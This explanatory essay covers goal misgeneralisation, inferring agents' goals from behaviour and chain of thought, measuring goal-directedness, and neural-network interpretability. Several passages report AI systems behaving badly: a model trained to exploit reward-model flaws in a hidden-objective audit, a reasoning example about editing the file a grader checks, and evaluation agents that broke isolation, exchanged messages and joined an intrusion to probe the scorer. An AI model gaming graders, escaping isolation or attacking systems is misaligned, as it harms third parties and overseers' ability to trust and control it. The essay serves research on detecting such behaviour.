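Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires the agent to earn a low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as a low reward. This matters for CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin can still collect it in more than half the levels.

### How much variety does training need?

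The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and more variety reduced the misses further. The maze agent needed more variety before its behavior changed. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

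A few informative episodes may not be enough because they barely change the average return. If the coin in the corridor is on the left in 1% of episodes, the expected return is 0.982 for (4, 0) and 0.972 for (0, 4). Each policy would have to be run for about 2,000 episodes before this difference was twice its typical error. A search that stops when it is within 0.01 of the best policy's return could stop at either.

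Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this point and test it in three maze games. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal led to different behaviour. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the substitute until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

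They propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return. In the corridor, the policy (0, 4) has a regret of 0.018 with the coin on the right and 0.982 with it on the left. An adversary that looks for high regret would therefore keep putting the coin on the left until the policy changed. Low return would be a worse criterion, because the adversary could pick levels that no policy can solve.

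In the game with cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The strongest method, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The best return is usually unknown in practice, and when the same method used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Regret-based methods also can't help if the adversary can't find or make a level that separates the goals, or if the reward is wrong on such a level.

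Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without new rewards. Their company's proprietary method compares pictures from training with unrewarded pictures from levels where the coin has moved, and produces two reward functions that both fit the training data. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin, and after further training with that reward function the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. When nobody chose and the agent tried to satisfy both reward functions, it got the coin in 65.42%. The method can help when one of the reward functions it produces matches the right goal, but the evidence comes from one game and from the company that owns the method.

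### Predicting the goal from the training history

An agent's whole training history may help to predict its goal even if the final stage of training doesn't determine it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Some agents had one target throughout, and others switched to a new one halfway. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

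Although training had never required the agents to choose between objects, their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices that they had not used to calculate them. For about 90% of pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. By the definition of preference as a disposition that holds across circumstances, these agents had preferences.

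The preferences also reflected earlier training. Agents continued to favour features of their first target after learning to find a second one that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second target's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have, presumably because the agent could already find the target without it.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite with the yellow gem, although both groups trained image-processing networks with PPO in mazes. We therefore can't assume that networks generally rely more on one kind of feature than another.

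Brown and Young explain their results with a model that closely resembles the corridor policy. An object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the function s turns this value into the probability that the agent goes to the object. Training with a single target and no distracting objects moves the model's hidden values in only one direction, which depends on the target's features. The components perpendicular to that direction stay as they were after the previous stage, just as w - b stays the same while training raises w + b.

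The model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effect of order well. They also trained each agent only once, and used one kind of network and one algorithm throughout.

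### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described its basic difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but it can't distinguish a reward for the coin from a reward for stepping right in the corridor, because both favour the training behaviour by the same margin.

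Some ambiguity would remain even if we saw the policy in every situation. Doubling all rewards changes nothing about which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and replace the reward R with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s),

where s is the situation before the action, s' the one after it, and γ the discount factor. Over an episode the added terms nearly all cancel, because each situation's Φ is added when the agent enters it and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, what remains is -Φ of the starting situation. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

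The new rewards can look very different from the old ones. Suppose an agent starts two squares from a coin, the coin is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 in the middle square and 0 at both ends. The reward for stepping into the middle becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for going on to the coin becomes 1 - 5 = -4. The discounted total is 4.5 - 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, the same as before. Someone who read these rewards one at a time would think the designer wanted to draw the agent to the middle square and punish it for taking the coin.

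We can learn more about an agent's goal from its behaviour if its mistakes follow a pattern. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely and the odds depend on how much better they are. The policy (4, 0) goes to the coin with odds of e^4 to 1, so on this assumption reaching the coin is worth 4 units more to it than missing it. The unit is the size of the noise, which we have to assume.

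*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2023) analyses how far different kinds of data can determine a reward function. Even the exact action probabilities of a noisily rational policy don't show whether the reward includes potential-based shaping, or how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each produces the same behaviour as 2 for A and 0 for B. The difference would matter only if the odds changed, so whether an ambiguity is serious can depend on how the inferred reward is used.

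All these methods assume something about how the agent gets from its reward to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, which can be any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

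Any reward function can fit any policy, given a suitable planner. We could describe (4, 0), ignoring its occasional slips, as a competent agent that values the coin. We could equally describe it as an agent that hates the coin and always picks the worst action by its own standards, or as one with no preferences that steps towards coins out of habit. More observations can't decide between these descriptions, because they all predict the same behaviour everywhere. The problem remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, where the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start.

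Choosing the simplest description of a policy does not reliably identify its goal. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Any such program needs only a short addition to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit description is already about that simple, since it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so an agent that hates coins but acts against its own goal is about as simple to describe as one that loves coins and pursues them competently. A realistic account of a person, with separate tastes and biases, is likely to be more complex than the habit description. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the realistic account has a very short name.

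Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions, such as which actions count as mistakes. People apparently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

### What an experimenter can add

A trained network is easier to study than a person in some ways. We know how it was trained, and a search that raises the return is unlikely to produce a policy that consistently acts against its own goal. We can also run the network in any environment we can build, as often as we like.

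*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises when experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. They don't hold for the CoinRun agent, which sometimes dies or gets stuck.

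Even so, imperfect experiments can rule out particular explanations, once someone has thought of them. In CoinRun, moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin", and opening the wall ruled out "go to the wall". But the player always starts on the left, so these experiments don't distinguish "go right" from "get away from the start".

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure how directed a policy is towards a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that gives a number to each outcome. A policy scores higher the better we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues that goal.

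To calculate the score, we consider policies that pursue the goal with different degrees of success. At each level of success we take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction contains nothing except the goal. We then pick the member of this family that best predicts the observed actions, and compare it with guessing at random:

score = the largest average of [log q(a | s) - log(1/n)],

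where q(a | s) is the probability that the predicting policy gives to the observed action, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the situations and actions of the policy we are studying. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. A policy that acts at random scores 0. In the corridor, which has two actions, the highest possible score is 1.

Suppose the coin is on each side half the time. The scores are then:

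| Policy | Goal: reach the coin | Goal: go right |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.87 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0.87 |
| (2, 2) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The measure separates the policies as we would hope. But if we use only the training situation, all three score 0.87 for both goals. The scores depend on which situations we include, and the measure can't replace the experiment of moving the coin.

It also depends on the list of candidate goals. The policy (2, 2) scores about 0.44 for the odd goal "go right if the coin is on the right, and otherwise don't care", much higher than for either simple goal. If we allow any utility function over situations and actions, we can always build one that rewards exactly what a policy does, which brings back the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

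Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the whole approach. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none. All routes are equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. In another, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so its movements can't show whether it was trying to get there. They also describe a stone that "craves" cheese. It does as well as a stone can, so its behavior can't show whether it has that goal.

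MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which seems to deal with most of these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but the sensible conclusion is that this maze can't provide evidence either way and we should test the mouse in another one. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do, then how fully it uses those abilities for the goal. This should help distinguish an agent that doesn't pursue a goal from one that can't reach it.

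Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not accept cheese it could eat only tomorrow. An experimenter can swap the cheese or delay the meal, and each test rules out some possibilities, but someone can always describe the goal in more detail. The corridor example has the same problem on a small scale, since the more detailed goal fits (2, 2) better.

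A policy's goal is even harder to work out when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To model the first mouse, we have to model what it expects the second to do, which includes what the second expects of the first. The exact calculations soon become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

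They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score reflects how well a formal model fits a system. They also question whether behaviour is best explained by internal goals that cause it, and suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges among many interacting agents.

We can accept much of this and still keep the measurements. Once we have specified the goals and the levels, it is a matter of fact whether "goes right" predicts the CoinRun agent better than "goes to the coin", and the answer is useful for predicting what the agent will do in the next level. But we can't conclude from the score that the network contains something corresponding to the goal. For example, the policy (4, 0) scores 0.87 for reaching the coin, but it consists of only one weight and a bias of zero.

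### Testing a language model's goals

A language model's prompt usually states a goal, but the model may instead follow another pattern that fits the examples it has seen. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but it often responded to 6 + 2 by asking, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", and Gopher tended to follow the second. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so the ambiguity isn't specific to policy search.

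Arghal and colleagues tested a more recent model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on grids where it had to reach a marked square. They reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the destination. These changes made no statistically significant difference to its performance, which is evidence against simple explanations such as a preference for going right. Its choices became less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as we would expect from an agent that is trying to reach the square and sometimes fails.

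They then added objects that looked useful. When a key was needed to open a door, the model fetched it and reached the destination every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the destination, one of them with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

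This resembles the agent that collected too many keys, but the cause may differ. Nobody had trained gpt-oss-20b on these grids with more chests than keys. It may have learned from text that keys in games are worth having. Either way, describing the model's goal as "reach the marked square" predicts most of its moves but misses a regular exception.

### Reasoning as evidence of a goal

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model that writes a chain of thought before it acts gives an observer text to read. That text can also affect what the model does, because the model computes each new token from the earlier ones, including its own. If it writes "the grader probably checks only the final file" and then edits that file, the sentence may well have influenced the edit.

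The chain of thought is also output of the policy, so inferring goals from it has the same difficulties as inferring them from behaviour. A model can write about an aim because the prompt suggests it but never act on it, or act on a learned habit without mentioning it. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may write acceptable reasoning that doesn't match its behaviour. This possibility made it hard for OpenAI's researchers to interpret the drop in o3's remarks about grading.

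Researchers can check an inference about a policy's goal if they already know the goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective they had chosen. They taught it a list of supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. It also exploited listed flaws that its training had never rewarded. This is some evidence that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, since a collection of separate habits wouldn't have covered the new cases.

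Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without being told. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used several kinds of evidence, including the training documents and the model's internal activity. Conversations also helped when auditors had the model write the user's side of the dialogue instead of questioning the assistant directly.

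The exercise shows that skilled people can talk to a model at length and miss an objective that affects many of its answers. One team's failure doesn't prove that behaviour is insufficient to identify an objective, because a different team with the same access might have succeeded, and the successful teams could search documents that described the supposed flaws. The exercise was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the model had a planted objective against which the teams' answers could be checked.

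In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted an objective in these agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined their behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

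The agents' own messages and reasoning are better evidence for this than the break-in, which would fit either aim. However, an agent might want to understand the scorer for different reasons. It might want a higher score by any means, or it might be unsure what the task required and be looking for the standard it had to meet. Agents with these different motives would behave differently if, say, the scorer rewarded something the instructions forbade. One description also may not fit all 700 agents.

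Evidence of this kind may become harder to get. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that people or programs reading it are less able to tell what the model is doing and why. Finding no trace of an unwanted aim in Astra's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that the model has none, though the change doesn't imply that Astra has a hidden goal.

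## Why are the parameters hard to read?

Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, look up the value of each one and run the model on any input. The companies behind many other models keep the weights secret, but secrecy is a different problem from opacity. Even with its weights published, Qwen3-32B is much harder to understand than a secret corridor policy would be if someone leaked its two parameters.

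Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". Researchers know exactly which mathematical operations a network performs, but not what they mean. He compared this to knowing the activity of every neuron in a human brain and how the neurons are all connected.

### One policy, many parameter vectors

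A single unit couldn't follow an instruction g to take the coin (g = +1) or avoid it (g = -1). Two hidden units are enough:

unit 1 = max(0, x + g - 1)

unit 2 = max(0, -x - g - 1)

probability of stepping right = s(8 × unit 1 + 8 × unit 2 - 4).

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Unit 1 outputs 1 when x and g are both +1, unit 2 outputs 1 when both are -1, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The policy therefore steps right with probability s(4) = 0.982 when the signs match and s(-4) = 0.018 when they don't, as the instruction requires.

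This network has nine parameters. Listed with those of unit 1 first, then unit 2, then the output, they are

θ = (1, 1, -1, -1, -1, -1, 8, 8, -4).

If we swap the two hidden units, the list becomes

θ' = (-1, -1, -1, 1, 1, -1, 8, 8, -4).

Four of the nine numbers have changed sign, but the policy gives the same probabilities as before for every input. Averaging the two vectors, which both encode the same working policy, gives (0, 0, -1, 0, 0, -1, 8, 8, -4). With these parameters, both hidden units always output 0, so the policy steps left 98% of the time whatever x and g are.

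The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 1.3 × 10^89. The network with 4,866 parameters has two such layers, so its units can be reordered in about 1.6 × 10^178 ways without changing what the network computes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this perhaps the most studied form of redundancy in network parameters.

We can also rescale a ReLU unit without changing the policy. For example, we can multiply unit 1's input weights and bias by 10, making it max(0, 10x + 10g - 10), and reduce its output weight from 8 to 0.8. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many settings give the same policy, and the size of a single weight is a poor guide to its importance. Other networks use tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(-z) = -tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weights leaves the policy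 unchanged. With 64 units, that gives 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, equivalent settings for each ordering of the units.

Reordering the units in a single network only relabels its parts, so these symmetries matter mainly when researchers compare networks. Unit 12 from one training run has no particular connection to unit 12 from another. Han and colleagues describe Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's units to line up with another's so that engineers can merge the two. The same redundancy affects programs that take weights as input, including language models trained to describe those weights.

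### Units with several jobs

We can say in a few words what each hidden unit in the nine-parameter network does. In larger networks, a unit often responds to inputs with nothing obvious in common. Interpretability researchers call such a unit a polysemantic neuron. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

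The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activation across several neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that features must then share neurons, because there are too few for each feature to have its own.

Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if the features have the activation patterns

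A = (1, 0), B = (-0.5, 0.87), C = (-0.5, -0.87).

The next layer detects A by multiplying the two activations by the entries of A, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. It does the same for B and C. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and -0.5 for B and C, so the next layer correctly gets 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer gets only half the correct value for each. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

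Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to all three features, positively to A and negatively to B and C. To identify B, they would have to look at both neurons. Larger layers can represent many more features because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 1,000 neurons, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in this example.

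However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose A and B are the strengths of two features, and one neuron's activation is A + B while another's is A - B. Each neuron responds to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and A can be recovered exactly as half the sum of the two activations. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives this kind of rotation as one of three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has measured how much the competing explanations contribute in trained models.

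Many researchers separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations by combining a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions are easier to interpret than single neurons, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't prove the theory.

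Neurons may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found they could explain a language model's behaviour with about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's answers.

### Cammarata's challenge

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had co-written the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks that was a misreading and that the neuron detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability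 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

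GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and in a 2023 project at OpenAI he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

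As Mowshowitz warns, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and methods, and counting poles can make a network look easier to interpret, because a neuron with one meaning at each end counts as two poles with one meaning each. The 70% figure concerns the same model as the 1.7%. It comes from a sample of 500, which gives a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, so the larger uncertainty is about what counts as "one main meaning". Even on Cammarata's estimate, about 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons would lack one.

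IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, with a technical paper still to come. It also quotes Nanda, who found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

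A loose definition is a serious problem because almost any list of things has something in common. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to the essay, illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all made in Italy. Italy makes many other things, so the theme would be convincing only if it also predicted which new inputs the neuron responds to and which it ignores. The V-shape explanation does this fairly well. An audit of thousands of neurons would need to test its descriptions the same way, preferably with people or programs that hadn't seen the inputs the descriptions were based on.

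Nanda's other worry, in the Hindustan Times, is that a researcher may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. A harmless-looking neuron could play a part in something dangerous when it fires together with another. This objection would stand even if Cammarata were right about every neuron he labelled. The V-shape neuron can't distinguish a cat from a car on its own, so the network must combine it with other neurons. A 2024 essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread raised the question of how researchers get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Nanda's team no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer networks and now favours methods it can test on practical safety problems, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

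I think the essay gives us good reason to look harder at individual neurons and to be less confident that superposition explains the ones that look mixed. It doesn't yet show how much of a network's behaviour we could explain from a list of labelled neurons.

### The missing reasons

Even with a correct label for every neuron, we might not know why a policy does what it does. For example, a robot might slow down on shiny floors because shiny floors were slippery in training and falling over reduced its reward. The policy only needs a connection from "shiny" to "slow". It doesn't need to represent slipperiness or the penalty for falling, and if the robot's owner fits wheels with better grip, the robot will still slow down.

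Sometimes no method of reading a policy's parameters could determine which reward function was used to train it. Reward functions that agree in every training episode produce the same updates, so two training runs with the same starting point and random numbers can end with identical parameters even though their designers rewarded different things.

A language model may represent reasons that it learned from text during pretraining, though these need not be what drives its actions.

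### Nothing rewards a tidy network

The return depends only on behaviour, so a messy network gets the same return as a tidy one that behaves the same way. In the nine-parameter network, for example, we could replace unit 1 with two copies whose output weights are 100 and -92. Together, the copies would do exactly what the original unit did with a weight of 8, but a reader would see two powerful influences working against each other.

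Changes that don't affect behaviour can also accumulate. If the mutations in a genetic algorithm have a standard deviation of 0.01, a parameter that has no effect on the return will typically drift about 0.2 from its starting value over 400 generations. Biologists call the corresponding process in genomes neutral drift. An exact gradient would leave the parameter at its random starting value, which is no more meaningful than the drifted one.

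Programmers keep their code readable partly because somebody will have to maintain it. Training doesn't favour readable parameters unless engineers add something that does. They often penalise large weights, which would discourage the pair of 100 and -92 but wouldn't stop two identical units from splitting a computation that one could do. Some researchers also argue that ordinary training tends to produce fractured representations, in which separate parts of a network each represent part of the same regularity.

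Some trained networks may be legible even though nothing in the search favours legibility. A tidy solution may be easier for the search to find, or may generalise better to varied training environments. Legibility is then a side effect that we can't count on.

### Behaviour that depends on a body and a world

In the 1990s Randall Beer used genetic algorithms to evolve small networks for simulated animals, then worked out mathematically how the networks behaved. One five-neuron network controlled a single leg. It received the leg's angle as input, and its neurons carried activity from one moment to the next.

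In his analysis of one such controller, Beer found that when he held the leg at a fixed angle, the network settled into a constant state, so it had no rhythm of its own. With the leg towards the back, the network moved towards a state that lifted the foot and swung the leg forward. The swing changed the angle, and the new input moved the network towards a different state, which put the foot down and pushed the body ahead. This brought the leg to the back again, and the cycle repeated.

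The rhythm of walking came from the network and the body together, so no component in the weights generated it by itself. Controllers that Beer evolved without the angle sensor did generate a rhythm by themselves. Both kinds could make the animal walk, so someone watching it couldn't tell which kind of network it had.

In Beer's 2003 study of a visual task, an agent moved left and right along the ground while objects fell towards it, and it had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The best agent scanned each object by moving back and forth beneath it. Its sensory input therefore depended on its earlier movements, so a researcher couldn't reproduce how it told the shapes apart just by showing the network a still picture.

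The circuit Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 is a more extreme case. He used a chip whose wiring could be changed by loading a string of bits. In one corner of the chip, 100 logic cells with 1,800 configuration bits had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock. Each cell reacted within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so it wasn't obvious how so few cells could measure the difference. A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 took about 5,000 generations to evolve a circuit that worked almost perfectly.

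Thompson then held individual cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Many didn't, but some did even though no wired path led from them to the output. These cells must have affected the rest of the circuit through some physical property of the chip that its logic diagram left out. When Thompson loaded the same 1,800 bits into another part of the same chip, performance fell by about 7%. The circuit was also reliable only across the roughly 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during evolution.

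Thompson had all 1,800 bits, but they didn't fully describe the mechanism. A software policy depends less on its hardware, since different computers give nearly the same outputs for the same weights. It can still depend on undocumented facts about its surroundings, such as the friction in a particular motor or a bug in a game. The weights determine how the network responds to its inputs, but to understand the policy we also need to know which inputs its actions will lead to.

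### Questions that are hard to compute

Some questions about a network are hard to answer even if we ignore its body and surroundings. In 2017, in a paper on a program called Reluplex, Guy Katz and four colleagues proved that a basic verification problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits makes a network of ReLU units produce an output within given limits. For example, an engineer might want to know whether any camera image could make a robot accelerate when something is in its way.

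No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time as the instances grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty here comes from the ReLU units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we specify which units do which, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But the 4,866-parameter network has 128 hidden units, and if they are ReLUs, there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, combinations to consider.

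Finding a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, can be just as hard. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2024 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest part of a network that produces the same output as the whole for a given input. Our example has about 2.3 × 10^14 possible sets of ten hidden units, and larger networks soon have too many sets to check.

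These results are about the worst case, so they don't imply that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and trained networks needn't resemble them. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, because their program could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

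A researcher may also be satisfied with a circuit that isn't the smallest possible, which is easier to find. She could remove hidden units one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the output, until no more can be removed. With 128 units, this takes at most about 8,000 trials, and the resulting circuit could still be small enough to study.

### Predicting, explaining and attributing a preference

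Understanding a policy can mean tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is predicting its output for a given input. If we have the weights, we can do this by running the network, even if it has billions of parameters. Prediction becomes hard when it must cover every input that might occur, as in verification, or when we don't know what the network's actions will lead it to observe next.

Describing a mechanism means saying what its parts do, accurately enough to predict the effects of changing them. In the nine-parameter network, unit 1 detects an instruction to take a coin on the right, and unit 2 detects one to avoid a coin on the left. If this is correct, deleting unit 2 should make the policy step into a coin on the left that it has been told to avoid, while the other three cases stay the same. The arithmetic confirms this prediction. Researchers have described some mechanisms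 in much larger networks, including circuits that appear to compute plans.

Attributing a preference to the policy is even harder. Suppose a lamp always hung over the coin in training. The nine parameters would be the same whether x came from a sensor that detects coins or one that detects lamps, so we need to know about the sensor before we can say which of the two the policy seeks. We also have to decide which situations count as evidence of a preference. If the instruction is missing and g is 0, both hidden units output 0, and the policy steps left 98% of the time wherever the coin is. We could call this a preference for the left or a meaningless response to an input that never occurred in training, and the parameters are consistent with both.

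## What have researchers found inside trained policies?

Suppose we give the corridor policy a hidden unit that copies the observation x, so that the policy steps right with probability s(w × unit + b). Anyone who records the unit's activation can tell which side the coin is on. This is true for both the coin-seeking policy (4, 0) and the right-going policy (0, 4), even though the right-going policy multiplies the unit by zero and so ignores it.

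We can test whether the information affects a policy's actions by leaving the coin on the left and setting the unit to +1, its value when the coin is on the right. The policy (4, 0) then steps right 98.2% of the time instead of 1.8%. The policy (0, 4) steps right 98.2% of the time with or without the change.

Most research on the inside of trained policies applies these two steps to larger networks. The first step usually uses a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. Given the list of activations g, it computes the score w_k · g for every answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

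A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information, as in the policy (0, 4). It can also succeed by computing the answer itself, since a large enough probe given a chess position could learn to play chess. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with control probes, which they train on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

In the second step, researchers change the activations and watch how the agent behaves. They can add a vector to the activations, set them to zero (ablation), or replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching). These experiments need controls too, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the network, and it is easier to disrupt an agent's behaviour than to redirect it.

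Setting the unit to +1 gave the policy (4, 0) false information about where the coin was. It stepped towards where the coin would have been, so the edit changed its destination, but its goal was still to reach the coin.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

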